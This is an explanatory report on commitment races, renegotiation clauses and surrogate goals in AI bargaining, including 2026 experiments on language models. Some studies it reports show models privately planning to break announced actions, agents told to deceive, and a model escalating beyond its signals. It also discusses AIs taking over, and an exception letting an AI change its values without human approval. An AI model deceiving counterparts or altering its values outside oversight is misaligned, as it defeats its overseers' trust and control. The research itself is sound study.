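These calculations assume that each agent correctly estimates how often the other makes hard demands. If each estimates 10%, both make hard demands with or without renegotiation, and renegotiation gets them 30 each instead of nothing. But if each estimates 30%, both would stay flexible without renegotiation and get 50 each, whereas with renegotiation at *r* = 30, both make hard demands and get only 30.

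Accurate estimates matter most when a clash would be catastrophic. Suppose each agent would lose 950 units in a clash. In the mixed equilibrium, each would then make the hard demand only 1% of the time and expect 49.9 units, so renegotiation could improve little. But if each wrongly estimated only a 0.5% chance that the other would make the hard demand, both would make it and clash. The case for renegotiation is therefore strongest where agents are likely to misjudge each other, as they may well do in a commitment race.

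### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

An agent that foresees moral hazard might take part in an SPI only if this gives the other side no reason to demand more. DiGiovanni considers it an open question how agents would make this condition precise, but he suggests two candidates. Participation independence means that an agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart participates. Foreknowledge independence means that an agent demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its counterpart would not participate.

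An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second, because its demand can depend on what it expects its counterpart to choose even when the actual choice has no effect. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart participates, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not participate.

The agents in the *r* = 30 equilibrium are in the same position. They choose their demands simultaneously, so neither can react to whether the other participates, and participation independence holds. But each makes the hard demand half the time because it expects renegotiation. If an agent had known that its counterpart would make the same demands but refuse to renegotiate, it would have expected 30 on average from a hard demand and 45 from staying flexible, so it would have stayed flexible. Foreknowledge independence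 therefore fails.

Under participation independence, the other side's demand does not depend on whether an agent participates, so participating cannot weaken that agent's bargaining position. In the simultaneous setting, DiGiovanni says that this condition and the paper's assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer an SPI.

Yet both agents can end up worse off even when each has good reason to participate. Once the demands are fixed, agreeing to renegotiate gives an agent 30 units instead of nothing if the demands clash, and changes nothing if they don't. Both therefore agree, and each expects 45 units, although each would have expected 48 if renegotiation had been impossible. Participation independence makes it safe to join an existing arrangement, but it doesn't show that introducing the arrangement was a good idea.

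DiGiovanni says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is protection against harm when others do not use SPIs. Suppose developers give their AI a renegotiation clause but have it make the same demands it would make if it could not rely on the clause. If other AIs then refuse to renegotiate, the clause has at least not made their AI more aggressive.

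In the 100-unit example, A's mistaken confidence in renegotiation would hurt B but not A. Suppose A expects renegotiation and makes the hard demand half the time, but B has no renegotiation clause and still makes it a fifth of the time. They now clash and get nothing 10% of the time instead of 4%. B's expected share falls from 48 units to 42, while A's stays at 48.

### Programs that demand 50% and 80%

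DiGiovanni's provisional formal definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence each have two requirements. Both require what he calls demand preservation, which means that adding the SPI leaves a program's demand unchanged. Participation independence also requires that the agent would have chosen the same program even if the others had used their original programs without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence also requires that the agent would have chosen the same program if it had believed the others would use those original programs.

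His example of two agents bargaining over a successor AI's values shows how demand preservation works. They submit their programs simultaneously to a central server. With renegotiation clauses, the programs do the following:

| | If the other has no renegotiation clause | If the other has one |
|---|---|---|
| A's program | Demands 50% | Demands 50%; if refused, proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices |
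| B's program | Demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if refused | Demands 80%; if refused, makes the same proposal as A |

The clauses preserve both demands, since A's program always asks for 50% and B's always asks for 80%.

In the example, the agents settle on their demands before they consider SPIs, so the prospect of a milder fight cannot have influenced those demands. But B might have chosen the same program because it expected renegotiation. Suppose B can demand 50%, which is worth 50 to it and which A is sure to accept. B thinks there is a 70% chance that A would accept a demand for 80%, which is worth 80 to B. The doomsday device would give B a payoff of -100, while the less destructive fight would give it 20.

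Without renegotiation, demanding 80% would be worth 26 on average (0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100), so B would ask for 50%. If B is sure that A will renegotiate, the same demand is worth 62 (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), so B asks for 80%. The clause still preserves B's demand, and the program asks for 80% whether or not A has a clause, but B would not have chosen that demand without expecting renegotiation. If A turns out to have no clause and refuses, B's program triggers the doomsday device.

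### Why Clippy opts out

Fear of harder demands can also stop an agent from joining a compromise procedure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* illustrates this with Friendly, an AI that shares its makers' goals, and Clippy, an AI that does not. They could avoid a fight by agreeing to Yudkowsky's procedure of successive counteroffers.

Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down if the two don't use the procedure, and does not think a fight would be especially damaging. Friendly has not yet credibly committed to a demand. Clippy expects that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know they can avoid the worst conflict and will demand more than if Clippy had opted out, so Clippy opts out.

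The 100-unit example shows how much Friendly's behaviour would have to change to justify this decision. Suppose Clippy demands 60 and thinks there is a 10% chance that Friendly will also make a hard demand. Without a compromise procedure, Clippy expects 54 units. With a procedure that gives each side 30 after a clash, Clippy would expect 57 if Friendly behaved the same way. But if the procedure raises the chance of a hard demand from Friendly above 20%, Clippy does better by opting out. At 50%, Clippy expects only 45 units from taking part.

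DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should not be so confident that Friendly will back down, but he says this would need a separate argument.

### Checking what an agent would have done

Friendly might remedy this by committing to demand no more if Clippy participates than it would if Clippy opted out. To rely on this promise of participation independence, Clippy needs to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out.

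In a program game, Clippy's program could check this by reading Friendly's code. Outside that setting, Friendly may go through a period in which many things could influence it before it settles on its demand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved at the end of that period if its beliefs had been different. This could be harder than verifying other commitments, such as a promise to accept a particular division.

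Foreknowledge independence can be even harder to check, because the reason for an agent's demand may not be clear from its final code. A program that always demands 60% looks the same whether its designers would have chosen that figure anyway or chose it because they expected renegotiation. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years. He says it would be a problem if this person's knowing that they would use surrogate goals changed many of their decisions in the meantime, including how they trained their AI systems.

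The remedy also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to take part or opt out. Suppose Friendly initially thinks there is a 15% chance that Clippy will make a hard demand. That is below the 20% threshold without renegotiation, so Friendly would make a hard demand. But if Friendly took opting out as a sign of toughness and raised its estimate to 40%, it would stay flexible. If Friendly had promised to demand no more from Clippy for taking part than for opting out, it would then have to stay flexible in both cases. Clippy could safely take part, but Friendly would have given up its hard demand because of what it would have inferred if Clippy had opted out.

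DiGiovanni's agenda lists the need for precise verification as an assumption that future work might relax. For example, one could give an AI a surrogate goal and let it handle all the bargaining. Counterparts might then need to verify only that its goals had changed, without working out what it would otherwise have demanded.

An agent could adopt a policy of responding to threats against a harmless substitute as it would to equally credible threats against what it really values, perhaps without changing its goals more broadly. If the threatener would lose slightly less by carrying out the substitute threat, it should prefer to make that one. According to DiGiovanni, neither side would then have a reason to change its demands, except that the threatener might raise its demand very slightly.

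Deflecting threats onto a surrogate goal becomes harder when threateners have private information. An agent may have to make its surrogate goal more attractive to threaten, which weakens its bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) finds that the agent cannot make this loss arbitrarily small and still be confident that threateners will target the surrogate goal. The loss may still be worth accepting if the deflected threats would be harmful enough.

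The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An AI that sets its demands before adopting the goal can expect future threats to target something it does not yet care about, so it may demand more. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that if foreknowledge independence is necessary, surrogate goals are more likely to work only when agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It is still unresolved whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. He plans to look for concrete cases where the difference between the two standards matters, and to work out which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to successors with surrogate goals.

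## Whether agents become capable before they commit

Surrogate goals and renegotiation clauses may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments. A very capable AI might realise this in time. But the first AI able to make a high-stakes binding commitment may be much less capable, and its developers may already have made some commitments for it. The reply that capable agents would avoid a commitment race therefore assumes that agents will learn to reason well about commitments before they, or the people who build them, make any that they cannot undo.

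### Power before understanding

An AI can enter high-stakes bargaining because it controls valuable resources, or because a government or company has asked it to negotiate. It doesn't need to understand commitment races in either case. In the discussion under his 2023 post, DiGiovanni argued that a generally capable AI may lack this understanding. He thought these races were surprisingly subtle, and unfamiliar to any intelligence that had not specifically thought about them. An agent may be good at problems that involve no other agents, or at collective action problems, and still be bad at commitment races. He thought it complacent to assume that early AIs would do better than people who specialise in the subject.

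The time AIs take to understand commitment races matters. To use invented figures, suppose two AIs each have a 5% chance per year of locking in a demand with no renegotiation clause, and this risk ends once both understand commitment races. If that takes one year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them locks in such a demand. If it takes five years, the chance is about 40%. These chances don't depend on how capable the AIs eventually become. Renegotiation needs a clause on both sides, so one early mistake is enough to prevent it.

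In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents' abilities can change over time. Before bargaining begins, each AI can commit to limits on its later strategy, open or close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. An AI can therefore make a partial commitment early, such as handing its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, and choose a full strategy once it knows more.

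However, an AI may know which strategy it wants before it can prove to others that it has adopted that strategy. If Alice is in this position, Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand incompatible with her strategy, hoping to influence her. Alice could close her channel until she is ready, like a driver in Chicken who puts on a blindfold, but Bob may do the same.

The model leaves out the choices of human developers, which may come before any of these steps. For example, developers could publish a specification that requires an AI to bargain by strong norms of impartiality, and others could check it. An AI trained on such a document would start with a bargaining commitment it had not chosen.

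### A safety rule that blocks a surrogate goal

DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example of how a sensible precaution could go wrong. Developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, to keep it from acquiring bad ones. Later, a war between AIs wipes out humanity, and the surviving AI has nobody left to approve a surrogate goal.

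The surviving AI still cares about its original values, and other AIs can threaten them. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy something worth 100 units to the AI unless it gives in. If the AI refuses one such demand in five and the rival always carries out its threat when refused, the AI loses an average of 20 units per threat through destruction. With a surrogate goal, the AI could refuse just as often without this loss, because the rival would carry out a harmless threat instead. The rule forbids the AI from adopting a surrogate goal, even though the people who wrote the rule would probably have approved.

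DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the new value is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot consult humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge whether both conditions held, and an AI with bad values might describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal. Developers could reduce this danger by specifying the surrogate goal in advance. They could also leave the AI's values unchanged and permit it only to respond to certain harmless threats as it would to real ones.

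The exception might also come too late. In the example, a catastrophic war has already happened, and the AI may have made bargaining commitments that make a surrogate goal less useful. It would be safer to settle the matter while the developers can still approve.

DiGiovanni calls this kind of failure "implementation lock-out", because the agent can no longer make the change. In "incentive lock-out", the agent can still offer a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), but others no longer have a reason to accept it. This could happen if an AI chooses inflated demands first and adopts a surrogate goal afterwards. Waiting could also cause it. If SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has moved first, developers who put off the decision until they understand more may lose the option.

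### Leaving the problem to wiser systems

DiGiovanni accepts that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs by default. But he doubts that this is overwhelmingly likely, and he thinks the stakes justify reducing the remaining risk.

Kokotajlo is also optimistic and expects AIs to handle such conflicts much better than people do. Even if they were no better, he thinks AIs that took over the world would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually create a stable government. He adds that a narrow consequentialist that came to understand commitment races would have a reason to become a different kind of agent.

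His proposal that AIs avoid studying their adversaries until they have better theory is relatively undemanding for an early system, which need not yet know how to bargain well. Human developers can similarly defer. In the same discussion, DiGiovanni favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, while people ensure that SPIs or something similar are in place before it is too late.

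Both kinds of deferral need an initial period in which developers avoid decisions that restrict the options of later systems. If a company puts an AI to work on important negotiations immediately, the AI may have no such period.

Wei Dai questioned why AIs that learn from people or defer to them should be better at this than people are. He noted that most philosophers seem to have the intuitions behind causal decision theory, under which a responder in the Ultimatum Game accepts $1. He also warned that future threats may be unlike anything in human evolution or history, so people may handle them even worse than present ones.

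Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that defer to people would be about as good at this as those people. He thinks this scenario accounts for a large part, possibly most, of the probability that AI development leads to terrible conflict. AIs that learn from people without deferring to them could still surpass them.

Dai suggested that AIs might learn from AI safety researchers, who seem to have better intuitions. But another participant knew of groups that had fallen into lasting mutual retaliation even though they were trying hard to be rational and some were interested in the theory of rational agents. Like Kokotajlo's two AIs, these groups had coordinated on slightly different principles.

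More thinking may not remove an inherited mistake. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so the incentives of later AIs may depend on what earlier AIs or humans believed. For example, an AI that has absorbed causal decision theory may use it to judge any proposed replacement.

### What current models understand

Today's language models offer some evidence about which abilities come first. DiGiovanni's informal impression in April 2026 was that they were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even when given a lot of context, though they helped with some conceptual tasks.

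AI agents now have considerable skill in formal mathematics. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes 159,000 lines of computer-checkable mathematics about programs that read each other. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it during a project of about two months. The human researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. So an AI could be excellent at proving what follows from a commitment while people still decide which commitments are worth studying.

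*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests a skill closer to the one early AIs would need. It contains 951 critiques of positions in decision theory, AI safety, ethics and other fields, which experts rated for qualities such as strength and correctness. Generally more capable models scored better, which supports the optimists. However, reasoning at length before answering did not usually improve a model's score, so a model that thinks before committing may choose no better than one that commits immediately.

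DiGiovanni's agenda plans more direct tests of whether models:

- make or recommend commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them
- suggest SPIs in situations where they would clearly help
- understand SPIs after reading a definition, and know which questions experts still dispute
- look for relevant information before making a high-stakes decision

The tests would begin with simple conversations and progress to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents. The agenda already pointed to a preliminary example, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow and discusses what should count as an unambiguous failure. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk has also published a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The Center estimates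 that only about 2.5 full-time-equivalent people work on SPIs.

### Giving a model a surrogate goal

If developers can give a model a surrogate goal, the model does not have to invent one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of the same threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours in one version and to burn the same amount of money in the other.

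If the surrogate goal works, the model gives in to both threats equally often. The researchers tried simply explaining the goal in the model's instructions, and also fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples. Another method has three steps:

1. The model decides whether the threat is against the surrogate goal.
2. If it is, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
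3. In a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

The separate conversation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The fourth method combined these steps with fine-tuning for the rewriting. To check for side effects, the researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The main methods compared as follows:

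| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Average change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Much worse than the others | Slightly over 5%, or over 10% if the model could not reason before answering |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Developers can therefore produce much of the desired behaviour in models that probably do not understand the idea well. But the scenarios had no real opponent, so they did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. Each harmless threat also had an obvious equivalent, and such equivalents may be hard to find when several parties are involved or the victim can respond in many ways.

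An incidental finding supports Dai's concern about inherited weaknesses. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to threats of things that didn't matter to the victim as readily as to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human text. People seldom make such pointless threats, so a model may learn that victims give in but not learn to check whether the threat matters.

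### Bargaining with contracts and readable programs

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models benefit from binding agreements. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of coloured squares, and each must use up a chip of the matching colour for every step. Neither player has chips of the other's colour, so on many boards at least one needs help. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but the promises are not binding.

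Six models played on 80 boards. Without contracts, they failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When the players could first negotiate a contract that software would enforce, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

The models did less well when their bargaining positions were unequal. On half the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Without contracts, no model reached an outcome on these boards that left both players better off than if they had not interacted. Enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In another version, where players could promise each other points, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points.

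On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract enforced by software, and 46% with a contract written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model. Players relied too heavily on the ordinary-language contracts and proposed fewer of the extra trades they still needed. An early agreement can thus discourage useful bargaining later, even when it does not forbid it.

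These experiments do not reproduce a commitment race, because a contract required both players' consent before either moved. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work.

Other experiments used programs that can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84% when they disguised nearly all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But the guarantees for renegotiation programs assume perfect reading, and if two agents each independently misread 12% of programs, both would read correctly only about 77% of the time.

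Agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote their own programs for two games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. They revised the programs over ten rounds, after seeing their opponent's previous code. Researchers told some agents to cooperate without deception, some to deceive, and some just to maximise their score. Opponents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while score-maximisers took over in the coin game. All these agents could fix a bad program in the next round, which an agent with a locked-in demand cannot do.

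Models also differ on what counts as a commitment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six repeated games, forming a private plan and announcing an action before they acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as mere talk. This produced unequal payoffs in the first round, and the gaps lasted through all ten. In the conditions with the most deception, models that broke an announcement had privately planned to do so over 90% of the time.

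Models already seem familiar enough with Schelling's ideas. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises in which Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At intermediate levels, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, so an opponent that had come to trust its signals early on would have badly misjudged them later.

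### What such tests can show about later systems

DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones. He also thinks unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes situations, so a model could pass many tests and still make a disastrous commitment. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models become more alike in competitive reasoning but continue to differ in how they cooperate, both between companies and between generations. A model's cooperation today is therefore weak evidence that its successor will cooperate.

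The tests can still help identify the cause of a failure. Researchers could give a model the same decision with and without a short explanation of SPIs. If the explanation prevents the mistake, developers could add such material to the model's training or instructions. If it does not, they have a good reason not to let that model make irreversible bargaining decisions.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also includes Chicken and a game in which two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands exceed the total. The demand game resembles the 100-unit example, but the players do not choose when to commit or whether to allow renegotiation. A more direct test would add those choices, along with a delay before each player learned what the other had done. It would also pair different models, since two copies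 of the same model may agree only because they are identical. If clashes became rarer with each generation of models, that would support the claim that capable agents avoid the race.

Even that result would not show that agents become capable before they commit. The AI that makes the first important commitment may not be the most capable one available, and a developer can write a rule like the ban on changing values before any AI can point out the problem with it.
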